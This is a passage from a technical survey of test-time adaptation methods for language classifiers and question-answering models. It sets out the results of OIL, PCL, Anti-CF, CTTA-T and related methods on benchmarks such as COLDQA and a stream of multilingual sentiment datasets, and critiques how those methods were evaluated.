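| Dataset | No adaptation | Tent | Pseudo-labels | OIL | xTune alone | xTune + pseudo-labels | xTune + OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 53.13 | 53.95 | 53.83 | 56.65 | 55.41 | 55.95 | 58.46 |
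| NaturalQA | 44.38 | 48.14 | 50.88 | 54.49 | 47.44 | 53.90 | 54.27 |
| NewsQA | 45.56 | 45.61 | 46.05 | 46.77 | 47.98 | 48.50 | 47.45 |
| TriviaQA | 58.25 | 58.95 | 58.56 | 59.18 | 60.95 | 59.75 | 61.05 |
| SearchQA | 29.56 | 41.61 | 41.26 | 32.54 | 32.92 | 18.33 | 33.74 |

On SearchQA, whose passages come from a search engine, adapting on pseudo-labels raised exact match by 11.7 points with the ordinary source model but lowered it by 14.6 points with the xTune model, which was more accurate before adaptation. Ye and colleagues suggest that adaptation generally works better with a better source model, because its pseudo-labels are more accurate, but they don't explain why the opposite happened here.

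OIL avoided the loss but missed most of the gain. On SearchQA, Ye and colleagues kept the expert frozen at its source weights, so the student could learn only from the source model's answers. This limits how much the student can improve or get worse.

Improving the source model is also an alternative to adapting it. With the base model, xTune alone averaged 58.54 across COLDQA, higher than any adaptation of the ordinary model. With the large model, it averaged 61.51, slightly below OIL's 62.04. Using both gave the best averages, 59.63 for the base model and 64.57 for the large one.

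### How OIL works

The student and the expert both start as copies of the source model. For each new batch, OIL then works as follows:

1. The student's predictions go out as the answers.
2. The expert's top answer, $\hat{y}$, becomes the target. If $p$ is the student's probability vector, the basic loss is $-\ln p_{\hat{y}}$.
3. A filter drops the example if this loss is $\gamma$ or more.
4. A correction for source-model bias changes the loss for the examples that remain.
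5. The student takes one gradient step, and the expert's weights move slightly towards the student's, or not at all if the expert is frozen.

OIL also keeps up to five recent batches in memory and repeats the training steps on all of them whenever a new batch arrives.

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the filter keeps an example only if the student gives the expert's answer a probability above $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. It therefore selects for both confidence and agreement between the student and the expert. Ye and colleagues used the filter on NoiseQA, XQuAD and NaturalQA and turned it off elsewhere.

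The filter made a large difference in only one of the cases tested. With the large model on natural noise from speech recognition, exact match was 62.10 with the filter and 47.98 without it. Without the filter, the same model lost only 0.5 points on typing errors and 0.1 on translation errors, and the base model's average on natural noise fell by 0.2. Ye and colleagues did not compare the filter with a random selection of the same size, so the improvement on speech recognition errors could come from choosing better examples or from taking fewer harmful steps.

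The correction rests on the idea that the expert has habits from the source data that the student should not copy. Ye and colleagues measure this bias as the difference between the student's probabilities $p$ and the expert's probabilities $\hat{p}$. During training they add the difference to the student's prediction:

$$L = -\ln\big(p_{\hat{y}} + (p_{\hat{y}} - \hat{p}_{\hat{y}})\big).$$

The student answers questions using $p$ alone, without the difference. Suppose the student gives the expert's answer a probability of 0.70 and the expert gives it 0.80. The corrected value is 0.60, which raises the loss from 0.36 to 0.51, so the student has to become more confident in that answer to bring the loss back to 0.36.

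Without the correction, the base model's average fell from 57.06 to 56.68. The largest drop, about one point, was on the other domains, and the XQuAD score did not change. The drop in the average is small, but it removes more than half of OIL's advantage over ordinary pseudo-labelling on this model, leaving 0.23 points.

It is less clear that the correction removes bias. If the student and the expert both rely on the same local cue, their predictions agree and the measured bias is zero. This is likely at the start, when the two models are identical. When the two probabilities are equal, the formula doubles the gradient of the loss, so a larger step could also explain some of the benefit, unless the optimiser rescales the gradients.

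### Keeping predictions stable under noise

OIL is slow because it runs two models and reuses old batches. In *Test-Time Adaptation with Perturbation Consistency Learning*, a preprint marked as work in progress, Su, Ji and colleagues (2023) looked for a faster way to get stable predictions. They traced Tent's poor results on text to dropout. In image networks without dropout, Tent can leave the model in training mode without harm. In a Transformer, training mode keeps dropout on, which makes the answers and the training signal noisier. On synthetic NoiseQA questions, Tent's results with the base model improved as they lowered the dropout rate.

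Perturbation consistency learning, or PCL, turns dropout off in the encoder and adds noise only at the end. The encoder computes features $h$ for the text, and PCL makes a noisy copy:

$$h' = \text{Dropout}(h) + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The last layer classifies both versions. If $p$ is the prediction from $h$ and $p'$ the prediction from $h'$, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

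$$L = \sum_k p'_k \ln\frac{p'_k}{p_k}.$$

If a classifier gives a review a 0.80 probability of being positive and noise lowers this to 0.60, the loss is 0.105. If noise only lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93, the loss is 0.004. PCL therefore learns mostly from texts whose predictions change easily, and it doesn't directly reward confidence. But a low loss doesn't rule out failure, because a classifier that relies on a strong local cue can also be stable under noise, and one that assigns every text the same probabilities has a loss of zero.

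Su and colleagues tested PCL on NoiseQA, XQuAD and MLQA, updating only the layer-normalisation weights. The table gives average exact match and the number of examples processed per second.

| Method | Base model, exact match | Base model, speed | Large model, exact match | Large model, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 58.91 | 225.8 | 61.69 | 77.4 |
| Tent | 57.16 | 97.2 | 63.53 | 34.3 |
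| EATA | 56.95 | 95.9 | 63.61 | 34.3 |
| OIL | 60.46 | 12.2 | 64.77 | 4.2 |
| PCL | 60.03 | 104.7 | 64.85 | 36.7 |

PCL roughly matched OIL and was almost nine times as fast. It runs the encoder once per batch and reruns only the small last layer.

PCL was also tested on named entity recognition, where a model labels each word as part of a name, such as a person's or a place's, or as outside any name. This task is closer to ordinary text classification because the labels are few and keep their meaning. The texts came from RockNER, which replaces names and surrounding words to make the task harder. PCL raised BERT-base's average F1 score from 65.55 to 68.53, while Tent reached 67.07 and OIL 66.85.

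These averages combine many corrections with many new errors. PCL corrected 1,432 names that the source model had labelled wrongly, but mislabelled 985 that the source model had labelled correctly. Tent corrected 1,002 and introduced 1,038 new errors. Su and colleagues suspect that the new errors come from forgetting, but PCL made only slightly fewer of them than Tent. Its advantage came mostly from correcting more of the source model's errors.

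### Collapse towards the commonest answer

Many passages are too long for XLM-R, so developers split them into chunks and pair the question with each chunk. Most chunks don't contain the answer, and the correct prediction for them is position 0, which means "no answer". In *Beware of Model Collapse!*, Su, Ji and colleagues (2023) found that this imbalance makes Tent collapse on NaturalQA. The source model already predicted position 0 for most chunks. Tent made it do so more and more often, until it assigned nearly all the probability to position 0 for every chunk and the average entropy was almost zero.

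The same thing could happen to a toxicity classifier that sees mostly harmless comments. A confidence filter doesn't remove the danger, because confident predictions of the majority class pass through it. EATA has such a filter, yet with the large model it scored 24.87% exact match on the other-domain datasets in this study, compared with 27.65% for Tent and 46.17% for the source model.

Su and colleagues' remedy, Anti-CF, adds a penalty for moving away from the source model's predictions. With $p^s$ for the source model's probabilities and $p^a$ for the adapted model's, the loss for one text is

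$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H(p^a) + \alpha \sum_k p^s_k \ln\frac{p^s_k}{p^a_k}.$$

For the earlier review "Broke in a week", with a source probability of 0.30 for positive and $\alpha = 0.2$, the loss starts at 0.49. Raising the probability to 0.99 would bring the entropy close to zero, but the penalty would raise the loss to 0.57. Lowering the probability to 0.01 would reduce the loss to 0.20. The penalty thus discourages the model from changing its answer but still lets it become more confident in that answer. Like EATA's penalty, it can also preserve mistakes that rest on a local cue. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint can limit how much a model improves.

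Even a small penalty prevented collapse. On NaturalQA with the base model, exact match was 1.42% with $\alpha = 0$ and 42.69% with $\alpha = 0.1$. Larger values of $\alpha$ raised it by at most another 1.5 points.

To avoid running two full models, Anti-CF freezes the source model and adds a side block, a chain of small adapters with one adapter for every two Transformer layers. Each adapter combines the output of the previous adapter with the features from its two layers. One pass through the network gives both the source prediction and the adapted one, and gradients flow only through the side block. With the large model, Anti-CF took 15.4 milliseconds per example, compared with 12.4 without adaptation, 26.3 for Tent and 66.4 for OIL. It used about half as much memory as Tent. The adapters start with random weights, so Su and colleagues first trained them on labelled SQuAD questions. A developer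 therefore needs some labelled data for the task before deployment, but that data need not come from the target.

Anti-CF raised the large model's average on these datasets from 58.69 to 61.15 and the base model's from 55.33 to 56.16. Nearly all of the large model's gain came from NoiseQA, where exact match rose by 5 to 6 points. On the other domains it rose by only 0.07, and Anti-CF mostly kept the model from getting worse by keeping it close to the source.

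In an experiment with RockNER, the order of the texts greatly affected some methods. BERT had an F1 score of 56.9 before adaptation, and Tent raised it to 60.6. Su and colleagues then moved texts with a larger share of non-name words to the front. On the same texts and labels, Tent's score fell to 10.7 and EATA's to 15.7, a failure that a test on shuffled text would not have revealed. OIL stayed at 56.8, close to unadapted BERT, and Anti-CF reached 58.0.

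### Toxic comments and AI-written text

In *Addressing Distribution Shift at Test Time in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Singh and Ortega tested document classification, which neither study by Su and colleagues did. They used DistilBERT on CivilComments. For each comment, their method, MEMO-CL, makes 20 altered copies by replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing the text. It keeps only the copies whose predicted probability is within 0.1 of the original's. MEMO-CL then averages the predictions for these copies, takes a gradient step to lower the entropy of the average, and classifies the comment. It keeps the updated weights for the next comment, unlike MEMO, the image method it extends.

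Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points from 92.3%, and worst-group accuracy rose by 1.6 points from 53.7%. Averaging predictions on altered copies, without changing any weights, alone raised them by 1.1 and 0.8 points, so about half of the worst-group improvement did not need adaptation. The filter may also discard the most useful copies, because it rejects a paraphrase that drops a misleading identity term if the prediction changes sharply.

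Singh and Ortega report 1.21 corrected predictions for every spoiled one, which is hard to reconcile with the reported accuracies. The source model is wrong on only 7.7% of comments, so a net gain of 2.9 points would require a ratio of at least 1.6. The ratio and the accuracies may come from different data. The method also takes 10 seconds per comment, so running it on the full test set of 133,782 comments would take more than two weeks.

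More recent work on document classification often changes the problem by supplying extra information. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) adapts a detector of AI-written text using unlabelled new text and labelled human text. If human writing has stayed the same, anything in the new text that differs from it must come from an AI, so the detector can learn new AI styles without labels for them. The paper notes that the task is impossible if AI text matches human text exactly, and that human writing also changes, while recent text is no longer guaranteed to be human.

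*DriftGuard* (2026) updates a toxicity classifier with low-rank adapters. In one case, the data shifts from Jigsaw comments to DynaHate, a set of hate-speech examples written to fool classifiers. The paper compares updates on a mix of hard examples with updates on a random, balanced set. Balancing classes normally requires labels, so the results probably apply more to choosing examples for retraining than to learning from predictions. *CTTA-T* (2025) uses pseudo-labels, but on text whose distribution changes over time. In that setting, Tent had already scored lower than the unadapted model on XQuAD.

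There is thus much less evidence on sentiment, topic and inference tasks under a single fixed shift than on question answering. The COLDQA results should count as early findings about question answering only, and they depend heavily on the settings.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Three studies ran Tent with the same large version of XLM-R on some of the same data. Their exact-match scores differ by much more than the gains usually reported for new methods.

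| Target data | No adaptation | Tent in COLDQA | Tent in the PCL study | Tent in the Anti-CF study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseQA, synthetic | 65.55 | 52.91 | 71.08 | 70.07 |
| NoiseQA, natural | 64.17 | 54.29 | 68.57 | 67.21 |
| Other domains | 46.18 | 49.65 | Not tested | 27.65 |

In the COLDQA study, Ye and colleagues found that Tent harmed the model on noisy questions and helped it on other domains. In the Anti-CF study, Tent helped on noisy questions and did harm on the other domains. Ye and colleagues updated all the weights. For NoiseQA, they used a learning rate of 0.000001 and trained repeatedly on recent batches. For the other domains, they used a tenth of that rate and no repeats. The Anti-CF study updated only the layer-normalisation weights and used a rate of 0.00005 throughout.

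The comparison also casts some doubt on dropout as the main cause of Tent's failures. Ye and colleagues turned dropout off, and Tent still lost more than 12 points on synthetic noise with the large model. In the PCL study, dropout was left on and Tent gained more than five points. The experiment with the base model suggests that dropout may still matter when other settings are the same, but those settings can have a larger effect.

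Ye and colleagues chose the lower rate for Tent and pseudo-labels on the other domains because the first results there were bad. They did not run a full search for OIL, but they also varied its filter across datasets according to what worked well. Both choices required target labels, which a developer with only unlabelled text would not have.

They then took the xTune version of the base model and varied the learning rate and the memory size, which ranged from one to five batches. OIL improved on the source model at every setting when its expert changed very slowly or not at all, while pseudo-labelling was less reliable. A larger memory helped at low learning rates and hurt at high ones. In the Anti-CF study, Su and colleagues found that Tent lowered the base model's exact match on NaturalQA with every optimiser and learning rate they tried, so it was better not to adapt.

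Kim, Sun and colleagues, in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, proposed in 2024 a way to choose settings without target labels. It relies on a pattern that often appears when researchers test many models on the same source and target data. Let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which stretches percentages near 0 and 100. After this transformation, target accuracy is often a linear function of source accuracy:

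$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}) + b.$$

Finding $a$ and $b$ directly would require target labels. But the share of examples on which two models give the same answer often follows a line with the same $a$ and $b$, and measuring agreement requires no labels. The procedure has three steps:

1. Adapt models with many different settings and, for each adaptation method, pick the setting with the highest accuracy on labelled source data.
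2. Measure how often pairs of models agree on source data and on target data, and fit the line.
3. Use the line to turn each chosen model's source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy, and pick the method with the highest estimate.

For example, if $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is −0.4, a source accuracy of 90% gives an estimated target accuracy of 73%. Agreement is used to estimate target accuracy and rank the methods, but the settings are chosen by source accuracy alone.

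On damaged CIFAR-10 images, this choice of settings for Tent was on average 0.36 points worse than the best one available. On tissue images from different hospitals, it was 0.62 points worse, while an older rule that favours low entropy was 32.29 points worse. When the procedure chose a learning rate for damaged ImageNet photographs, it fell 9.70 points short of the best accuracy. Models with very low learning rates did not lie on the line.

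The main experiments of Kim and colleagues used only images, so they don't show that the procedure works for text. In their analysis of networks with batch normalisation, adaptation made the shift look mostly like a change of scale in the features, which keeps the line straight. This pattern was less consistent in networks with layer normalisation, which most text classifiers use, so the procedure may work less well for them. The procedure also needs labelled source data, although using 5% of it gave accuracy estimates almost as good as using all of it.

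*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested the use of agreement between models to estimate accuracy on text, but without test-time adaptation. The experiments included question answering and a shift from MultiNLI to SNLI, another dataset for the same task. The estimates were best when each model started training with a different random last layer. On SNLI, the average error was then 11.7% of the true accuracy, compared with about 15.5% when the models differed only in the order or selection of their training data. If the true accuracy is 70%, an 11.7% error is about eight points, much more than most gains from adaptation. The method may still rank two settings correctly if it overestimates both or underestimates both.

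A developer who adapts one source classifier with ten learning rates gets ten models that began with the same last layer. These models are likely to share many mistakes, especially if the source classifier relies on a local cue, and their high agreement would then make all ten look more accurate than they are. The line can also fail altogether, as on SearchQA, where the same paper reports that source accuracy does not predict target accuracy. Pseudo-labelling on SearchQA gained 12 points with one source model and lost 15 with another.

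## Benchmarks in which the text keeps changing

In tests with one fixed shift, researchers reload the source model before each new target set, so harmful updates from one set can't affect the next. A classifier in daily use usually isn't reset this way. When reviews of a new product arrive, a slang word spreads, or customers from another country join in, the model still has all its earlier updates.

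The main study of adaptation to text that keeps changing is *CTTA-T*, which Tianlun Liu and colleagues published at a conference in 2026. It contains a benchmark and an adaptation method called CTTA-T.

### Eleven tasks in a row

The long version of the benchmark is a stream of 11 question-answering tasks, most of them from COLDQA. Six have noisy questions, three are in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, and two, SearchQA and TriviaQA, come from other English domains. The short version has seven tasks, leaving out TriviaQA and the three tasks with natural noise. Each version comes in one fixed order and two shuffled ones.

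Tianlun Liu and colleagues started from two source models trained on SQuAD, XLM-R base and the same model trained with xTune. Besides familiar methods, they tested SoTTA and REM. SoTTA learns from a class-balanced store of recent samples and, like SAR, looks for flat regions of the loss. REM hides more and more of the input to create predictions of graded difficulty.

The table gives exact match in percent. The middle columns show the base model's results on the three long orders, sorted by when either SearchQA or TriviaQA first appears.

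| Method | Base, six orders | Arrives 7th | Arrives 5th | Arrives 3rd | xTune, six orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.23 | 55.94 | 55.94 | 55.94 | 58.45 |
| Tent | 26.81 | 36.04 | 19.69 | 8.27 | 43.01 |
| OIL | 38.72 | 37.77 | 43.48 | 28.07 | 46.50 |
| CoTTA | 39.09 | 47.65 | 23.77 | 15.99 | 53.90 |
| REM | 40.60 | 45.08 | 35.28 | 34.55 | 50.00 |
| SoTTA | 40.88 | 47.37 | 38.15 | 30.25 | 50.20 |
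| SAR | 52.11 | 53.08 | 52.77 | 50.36 | 55.25 |
| Anti-CF | 54.71 | 56.47 | 56.22 | 56.18 | 58.12 |
| CTTA-T | 55.86 | 57.74 | 57.63 | 57.71 | 59.41 |

All six older methods in the main comparison scored below the unadapted model on average, with both source models. Tent halved the base model's score. Anti-CF needs labelled source data for its side block, so it appears in a separate comparison. It gained half a point with the base model and lost a third of a point with xTune.

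CTTA-T gained 1.6 points over no adaptation with the base model and 1.0 with xTune. The F1 gains were 0.9 and 0.7 points, respectively. As in COLDQA, xTune alone helped the base model more than any adaptation method did, with a gain of 4.2 points.

The paper also compares CTTA-T with three large language models released between 2023 and 2025, which answered the questions without training on the task. CTTA-T averaged 57.64 over both source models, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 57.31, o3 at 56.39 and GPT-4 Turbo at 53.03. But the unadapted xTune model also beats all three, at 58.45, so this comparison is weak evidence that adaptation helps. Exact match also penalizes models that answer in their own words.

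The order of the tasks matters a lot for some methods. On the long streams with the base model, Tent, CoTTA, SAR, SoTTA and REM all do worse the earlier SearchQA or TriviaQA appears. On the short streams, Tent, SAR, SoTTA and REM do better as SearchQA moves from fourth to fifth to sixth. The pattern is weaker with xTune, where Tent and CoTTA do best on the long stream that puts TriviaQA third.

The sizes of the datasets may explain this. In COLDQA, SearchQA has 16,980 questions, while each noisy or foreign-language set has 1,190. If the benchmark uses them in full, SearchQA supplies 70% of the questions in a short stream but counts for only a seventh of the average. A model that collapses over SearchQA's thousands of questions also does worse on every later task, so the average falls further the earlier SearchQA appears.

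### How CTTA-T works

CTTA-T has a teacher and a student, which start as copies of the source model. It takes the text in batches of 16 and works as follows:

1. The student's predictions go out as the answers.
2. The teacher classifies the same texts. If the entropy of a prediction is below 40% of the maximum, the teacher's probabilities become the student's target.
3. For the other texts, the teacher makes several more predictions with dropout on, so that different units are off each time. CTTA-T combines these into a consistency score for each class, which is meant to be high when the runs agree on that class.
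4. CTTA-T uses the scores to refine the teacher's probabilities, and drops the text if its highest score is below a threshold.
5. The student takes a gradient step towards the remaining targets.
6. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, and move more if the text has changed.
7. A few randomly chosen teacher weights return to their source values.

With two classes, the entropy limit in step 2 corresponds to a confidence of about 92%. It is much more lenient in question answering, where every token position is a class. In a passage of 384 tokens, a prediction spread evenly over ten positions still counts as certain enough, so refining and filtering probably affect only the least certain answers.

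If $p$ is the teacher's prediction and $s$ the list of consistency scores, the refined target is

$$q = \text{softmax}\big(\text{softmax}(s) \odot p\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists class by class. The numbers inside the outer softmax all lie between 0 and 1, which makes the result rather even. With two classes, no refined probability can exceed 0.73, and with 384 positions none can reach 1%. If the code follows this formula, refining mostly trains the student to be less confident about uncertain texts, which is the opposite of what Tent does.

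The consistency scores themselves have a flaw. CTTA-T puts the predictions in a table with one row per run and one column per class, and uses singular value decomposition to split the table into directions $v_i$ with strengths $\sigma_i$. The score of class $j$ is

$$s_j = \sum_i \sigma_i v_{ij}.$$

Suppose four runs all give a review a 0.6 probability of being positive. The highest score is then 1.20. If the runs instead give 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but the highest score is 1.41 or 1.67, depending on the sign of the second direction, which neither the decomposition nor the formula fixes. Either way, the review on which the runs disagree gets the higher score, so the filter would be more likely to keep it.

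For step 6, CTTA-T tracks the main directions in which the embeddings of all texts so far vary. If $V_t$ holds these directions before a batch and $V_{t+1}$ after it, the share of its old weights that the teacher retains is

$$\alpha = 1 - \lVert V_{t+1} - V_t \rVert_F^2,$$

which CTTA-T then squeezes into a narrow range by replacing $\alpha$ with $0.0005\,\alpha + 0.9995$. For a change between 0 and 1, the teacher therefore takes over at most 0.05% of the student's weights per batch. Even at that rate, the student's weights need 1,386 batches, or about 22,000 texts, to make up half of the teacher. The measure also becomes less sensitive as the stream goes on. After 10,000 texts, a batch of 16 makes up only 0.16% of the data behind the directions, so a late shift registers less than the same shift would have done early on.

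### Random resets make most of the difference

Tianlun Liu and colleagues added the parts of CTTA-T one at a time and measured average exact match over the six orders.

| Version | Base | xTune |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.23 | 58.45 |
| Teacher and student only | 40.68 | 46.01 |
| With the variable update rate | 45.28 | 53.92 |
| With refining and filtering as well | 47.63 | 55.72 |
| With stochastic restoration as well | 55.86 | 59.41 |

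Only the last version beats the unadapted model. Once restoration is in place, the other parts matter much less. With the base model, replacing the variable update rate with a fixed 0.99 lowers the score to 55.36, and removing refining and filtering lowers it to 55.55, but both scores are still above the baseline. The paper doesn't test a teacher and student with restoration alone, a much simpler method that might get most of the gain.

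The randomness in restoration concerns the weights, not the texts, so its success is no evidence for learning from random samples.

It probably keeps the teacher close to the source model. Suppose each teacher weight has a 1% chance of being reset to its source value after every batch, and otherwise moves 0.05% of the way toward the student's weight. If the student stays at some distance from the source, the teacher settles at an average of about 5% of that distance from the source. The student can still move, but it keeps learning from answers close to the source model's. That would explain why CTTA-T's scores barely change with the order of the tasks and why its gain is small.

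Studies on images also suggest that models adapting to long streams need a way to return to their source weights. *RDumb* (2023) uses EATA's entropy loss and sample filter, omits its penalty on weight changes, and reloads the source weights at fixed intervals. The paper attributes the method's success to how quickly the model regains its best accuracy after a reset. With the most permissive entropy filter tested, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the version with resets didn't collapse. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply right after each reset and that one interval is unlikely to suit every stream.

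*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) resets an image model only when its predictions concentrate on a few classes much more than they normally do. Without labels, nobody can be sure whether the model has collapsed or the images actually come from a few classes. In the paper's experiments, unnecessary resets did no harm, and lowering the threshold to allow more of them even improved accuracy. If the same is true of text, 200 unhappy tweets about one football club might trigger an unnecessary reset but do little harm.

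SAR has its own recovery scheme, which raised an image Transformer's accuracy from 54.5% to 58.2% in one test in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), the paper that introduced SAR. This scheme may partly explain why SAR lost so much less than Tent on the text streams. The CTTA-T experiments omit an obvious comparison with Tent given a full reset every few hundred batches.

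### A confidence filter that did worse than no filter

Tianlun Liu and colleagues also replaced CTTA-T's refining and filtering with a plain confidence filter, which did worse than no filter at all. They attribute this to changing text causing wrong predictions with high confidence, which a confidence filter lets through. Refining and filtering together did best, followed by refining alone.

This fits the two-cue example, in which the filter stops working once the model has become confident in its mistakes. Another possible explanation is that dropping uncertain texts removes the updates that pull a drifting student back toward its teacher. CTTA-T's student learns from a teacher that stays near the source, and the two probably differ most on those texts.

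The experiment has no control that selects texts at random, so it can't separate the effect of choosing confident texts from the effect of using fewer texts. The differences are also likely to be small, because removing refining and filtering entirely lowered the score by only about 0.3 points.

### How fair the comparison is

Nobody had published results for these methods on such text streams, so Tianlun Liu and colleagues ran all of them. They gave every method a learning rate of 0.00001 and took the other settings from the original papers, most of which are about images. For CTTA-T, they chose the entropy and consistency thresholds that scored best on exact match and F1 on the question-answering data, which requires target labels. They set the consistency threshold to 1.2 for the base source model and 0.6 for xTune.

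The learning rate may account for much of the damage. It is 10 to 100 times the rates that Ye and colleagues used for Tent on noisy questions and other domains, where Tent faced one fixed shift at a time and slightly improved the base model. The CTTA-T paper doesn't report each method's results on each task with a fresh start and the same learning rate, so it is hard to tell how much of Tent's drop in performance comes from the changing text and how much from steps that are too large.

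OIL's results differ even more. Ye and colleagues ran it through a sequence of languages from the MLQA dataset without a reset, starting from the base model with xTune, and it beat the unadapted model in nearly every language. Pseudo-labelling often did worse than the unadapted model, especially towards the end of the sequence. In the CTTA-T benchmark, OIL lost 12 points with the same kind of source model. Both results may be right, since the MLQA sequence contains no noisy questions and no SearchQA, but the MLQA result shows that OIL can work on a changing stream.

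CoTTA may also have been at a disadvantage because it averages predictions over altered inputs, and the alterations for text included random deletion of tokens. In question answering, deleting a token shifts any later answer by one position, so the average mixes predictions about different words unless the code realigns them.

The gain over no adaptation is probably not due to random variation between runs. Tianlun Liu and colleagues repeated each experiment with three random seeds and report p-values below 0.01 for every order. The seeds change the dropout and the random resets but not the datasets, so the tests don't show that a gain of one or two points would carry over to other text.

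CTTA-T reportedly takes 0.043 seconds per text, compared with 0.032 without adaptation, which is a surprisingly small increase for a method that runs two models and repeats some predictions. In experiments by Su and colleagues, Tent alone more than halved the speed of the same base model.

### A stream of sentiment datasets

The benchmark's other stream is closer to ordinary text classification. The source model is a BERT classifier trained on SST-2, a two-class dataset of sentences from film reviews. The stream starts with IMDb film reviews, followed by six sets of reviews in different languages, always in the same order. The table gives accuracy in percent, with columns in that order.

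| Method | IMDb | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish | Japanese | Russian | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 87.64 | 92.01 | 58.71 | 50.63 | 77.05 | 44.08 | 64.81 | 67.85 |
| REM | 87.02 | 91.25 | 52.98 | 47.63 | 72.13 | 34.91 | 55.12 | 63.01 |
| CoTTA | 87.63 | 90.26 | 54.31 | 48.96 | 72.31 | 34.62 | 58.02 | 63.73 |
| SoTTA | 87.69 | 92.03 | 53.96 | 48.84 | 74.52 | 35.62 | 57.46 | 64.30 |
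| SAR | 86.75 | 91.59 | 54.58 | 49.45 | 76.95 | 39.86 | 61.57 | 65.82 |
| CTTA-T | 89.95 | 92.12 | 59.45 | 51.06 | 78.38 | 59.26 | 65.02 | 70.75 |

(The last column is the plain mean of the seven accuracies. The averages in the paper are about three points higher, for reasons it doesn't give, but they rank the methods in the same order.)

Again, all four older methods in the table finished below the unadapted model. On IMDb, which came first and so could not show harm from earlier datasets, the best of the four gained 0.05 points. The large losses came on later datasets, but those are also in other languages. Because the datasets were tested in only one order, it is impossible to tell how much of the loss came from accumulated updates and how much from the difficulty of adapting to Chinese or Japanese.

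Three quarters of CTTA-T's gain comes from the Japanese reviews, where accuracy rose by 15 points. The average gain on the other six datasets is 0.9 points. The unadapted classifier scored 44% on Japanese, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. If one class is much more common than the other, shifting many predictions to that class could produce most of the rise, even if the classifier is no better at telling the two classes apart in Japanese. The paper doesn't report accuracy for each class, which would show whether this happened.

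### Opinions on vaccines over 19 months

Public debate usually changes gradually, unlike a stream of separate datasets, which changes abruptly. Chuang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Domain Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Text Classification*, collected 5,002 tweets about COVID-19 vaccination from December 2020 to June 2022 and labelled each one as against vaccination or not. They trained a large BERT classifier on the first six months. Its macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores of the two classes, fell from 0.654 at first to an average of 0.509 over the next 13 months.

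Their best method is cumulative self-training. For each new period, they train a model on the labelled source tweets and all the pseudo-labelled tweets so far, use it to label the new tweets, and add these to the training set. A buffered version keeps the set at a fixed size by discarding the oldest examples, so pseudo-labelled tweets gradually replace the source tweets. In a one-pass version, the source model labels all the periods at once. All three begin with the labelled source tweets. The cumulative and buffered versions also train a new model for each period, so this isn't test-time adaptation in the strict sense, although it uses pseudo-labels in the same way.

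They ran the same comparison on tweets about company mergers, scientific terms in computer science abstracts, and news articles to be sorted by publisher. The table gives macro F1, averaged over the later periods.

| Method | Vaccine tweets | Merger tweets | Scientific terms | News publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 0.509 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.406 |
| One-pass self-training | 0.460 | 0.633 | 0.593 | 0.363 |
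| Buffered self-training | 0.569 | 0.697 | 0.520 | 0.469 |
| Cumulative self-training | 0.611 | 0.739 | 0.684 | 0.492 |
| Cumulative, classes not balanced | 0.511 | 0.742 | 0.461 | 0.377 |
| True labels for all periods | 0.687 | 0.785 | 0.822 | 0.651 |

Cumulative self-training improved all four classifiers, and on the vaccine tweets it closed 57% of the gap to a model trained with true labels from every period. Working through the periods in order seems to help because neighbouring periods resemble each other more than they resemble the source. The gains tended to be larger in periods whose text differed more from the source. In one period of the merger tweets, the self-trained models' scores fell as sharply as the source model's. They recovered in the next period, after examples from the difficult period had been added to the training set.

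The cumulative version beat the buffered one on every dataset. Older examples may dilute temporary cues, because a pattern that ties a name to a label for a month or two makes up a smaller share of a growing training set than of one of fixed size. Chuang and colleagues didn't test this.

Before each round of training, Chuang and colleagues balance the classes by repeating examples of the rarer ones until all are equally common. Without balancing, the gain on the vaccine tweets almost disappears, and the scores for scientific terms and news publishers fall below the baseline. The method does as well without it only on the merger tweets. If they trained the source-only baseline on unbalanced data, part of the reported gain could come from balancing the labelled source examples rather than from adapting to the new text.

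The choice of source model matters here too. FLAN-T5-XXL, a much larger language model than BERT, scored 0.795 on the later vaccine tweets after training on the source labels alone, well above the 0.687 BERT scored with true labels for every period. Cumulative self-training raised FLAN-T5-XXL's score to 0.821.

### From archived streams to live use

These experiments all replay archived datasets. None measures adaptation in a working moderation system, spam filter or customer-support classifier. The vaccine tweets come closest, because they are real posts in their original order, but nobody acted on the predictions.

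In live use, a classifier's predictions can change the text that arrives next, whereas a replayed dataset stays the same regardless of the predictions. If a spam filter becomes stricter about one phrase, spammers can reword their messages, and a moderation system that removes certain comments may change what people post.

*CTTA-T* warns that models that update without explicit human control may become hard to audit. If a user appeals against the removal of a comment, the version of the model that flagged it may no longer exist, and the current version may label the comment differently. To investigate, the operator would need either saved copies of the weights, or the source model plus a complete log of the texts and random choices behind every update.

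## Comparisons of confident, uncertain and random samples

In the CTTA-T experiments, a confidence filter did worse than no filter, but the results can't show whether it picked the wrong texts or too few of them. Most comparisons of selection rules have the same problem, because a filter changes which samples the model learns from, how many there are and often how far the weights move.

### A fair test of selection

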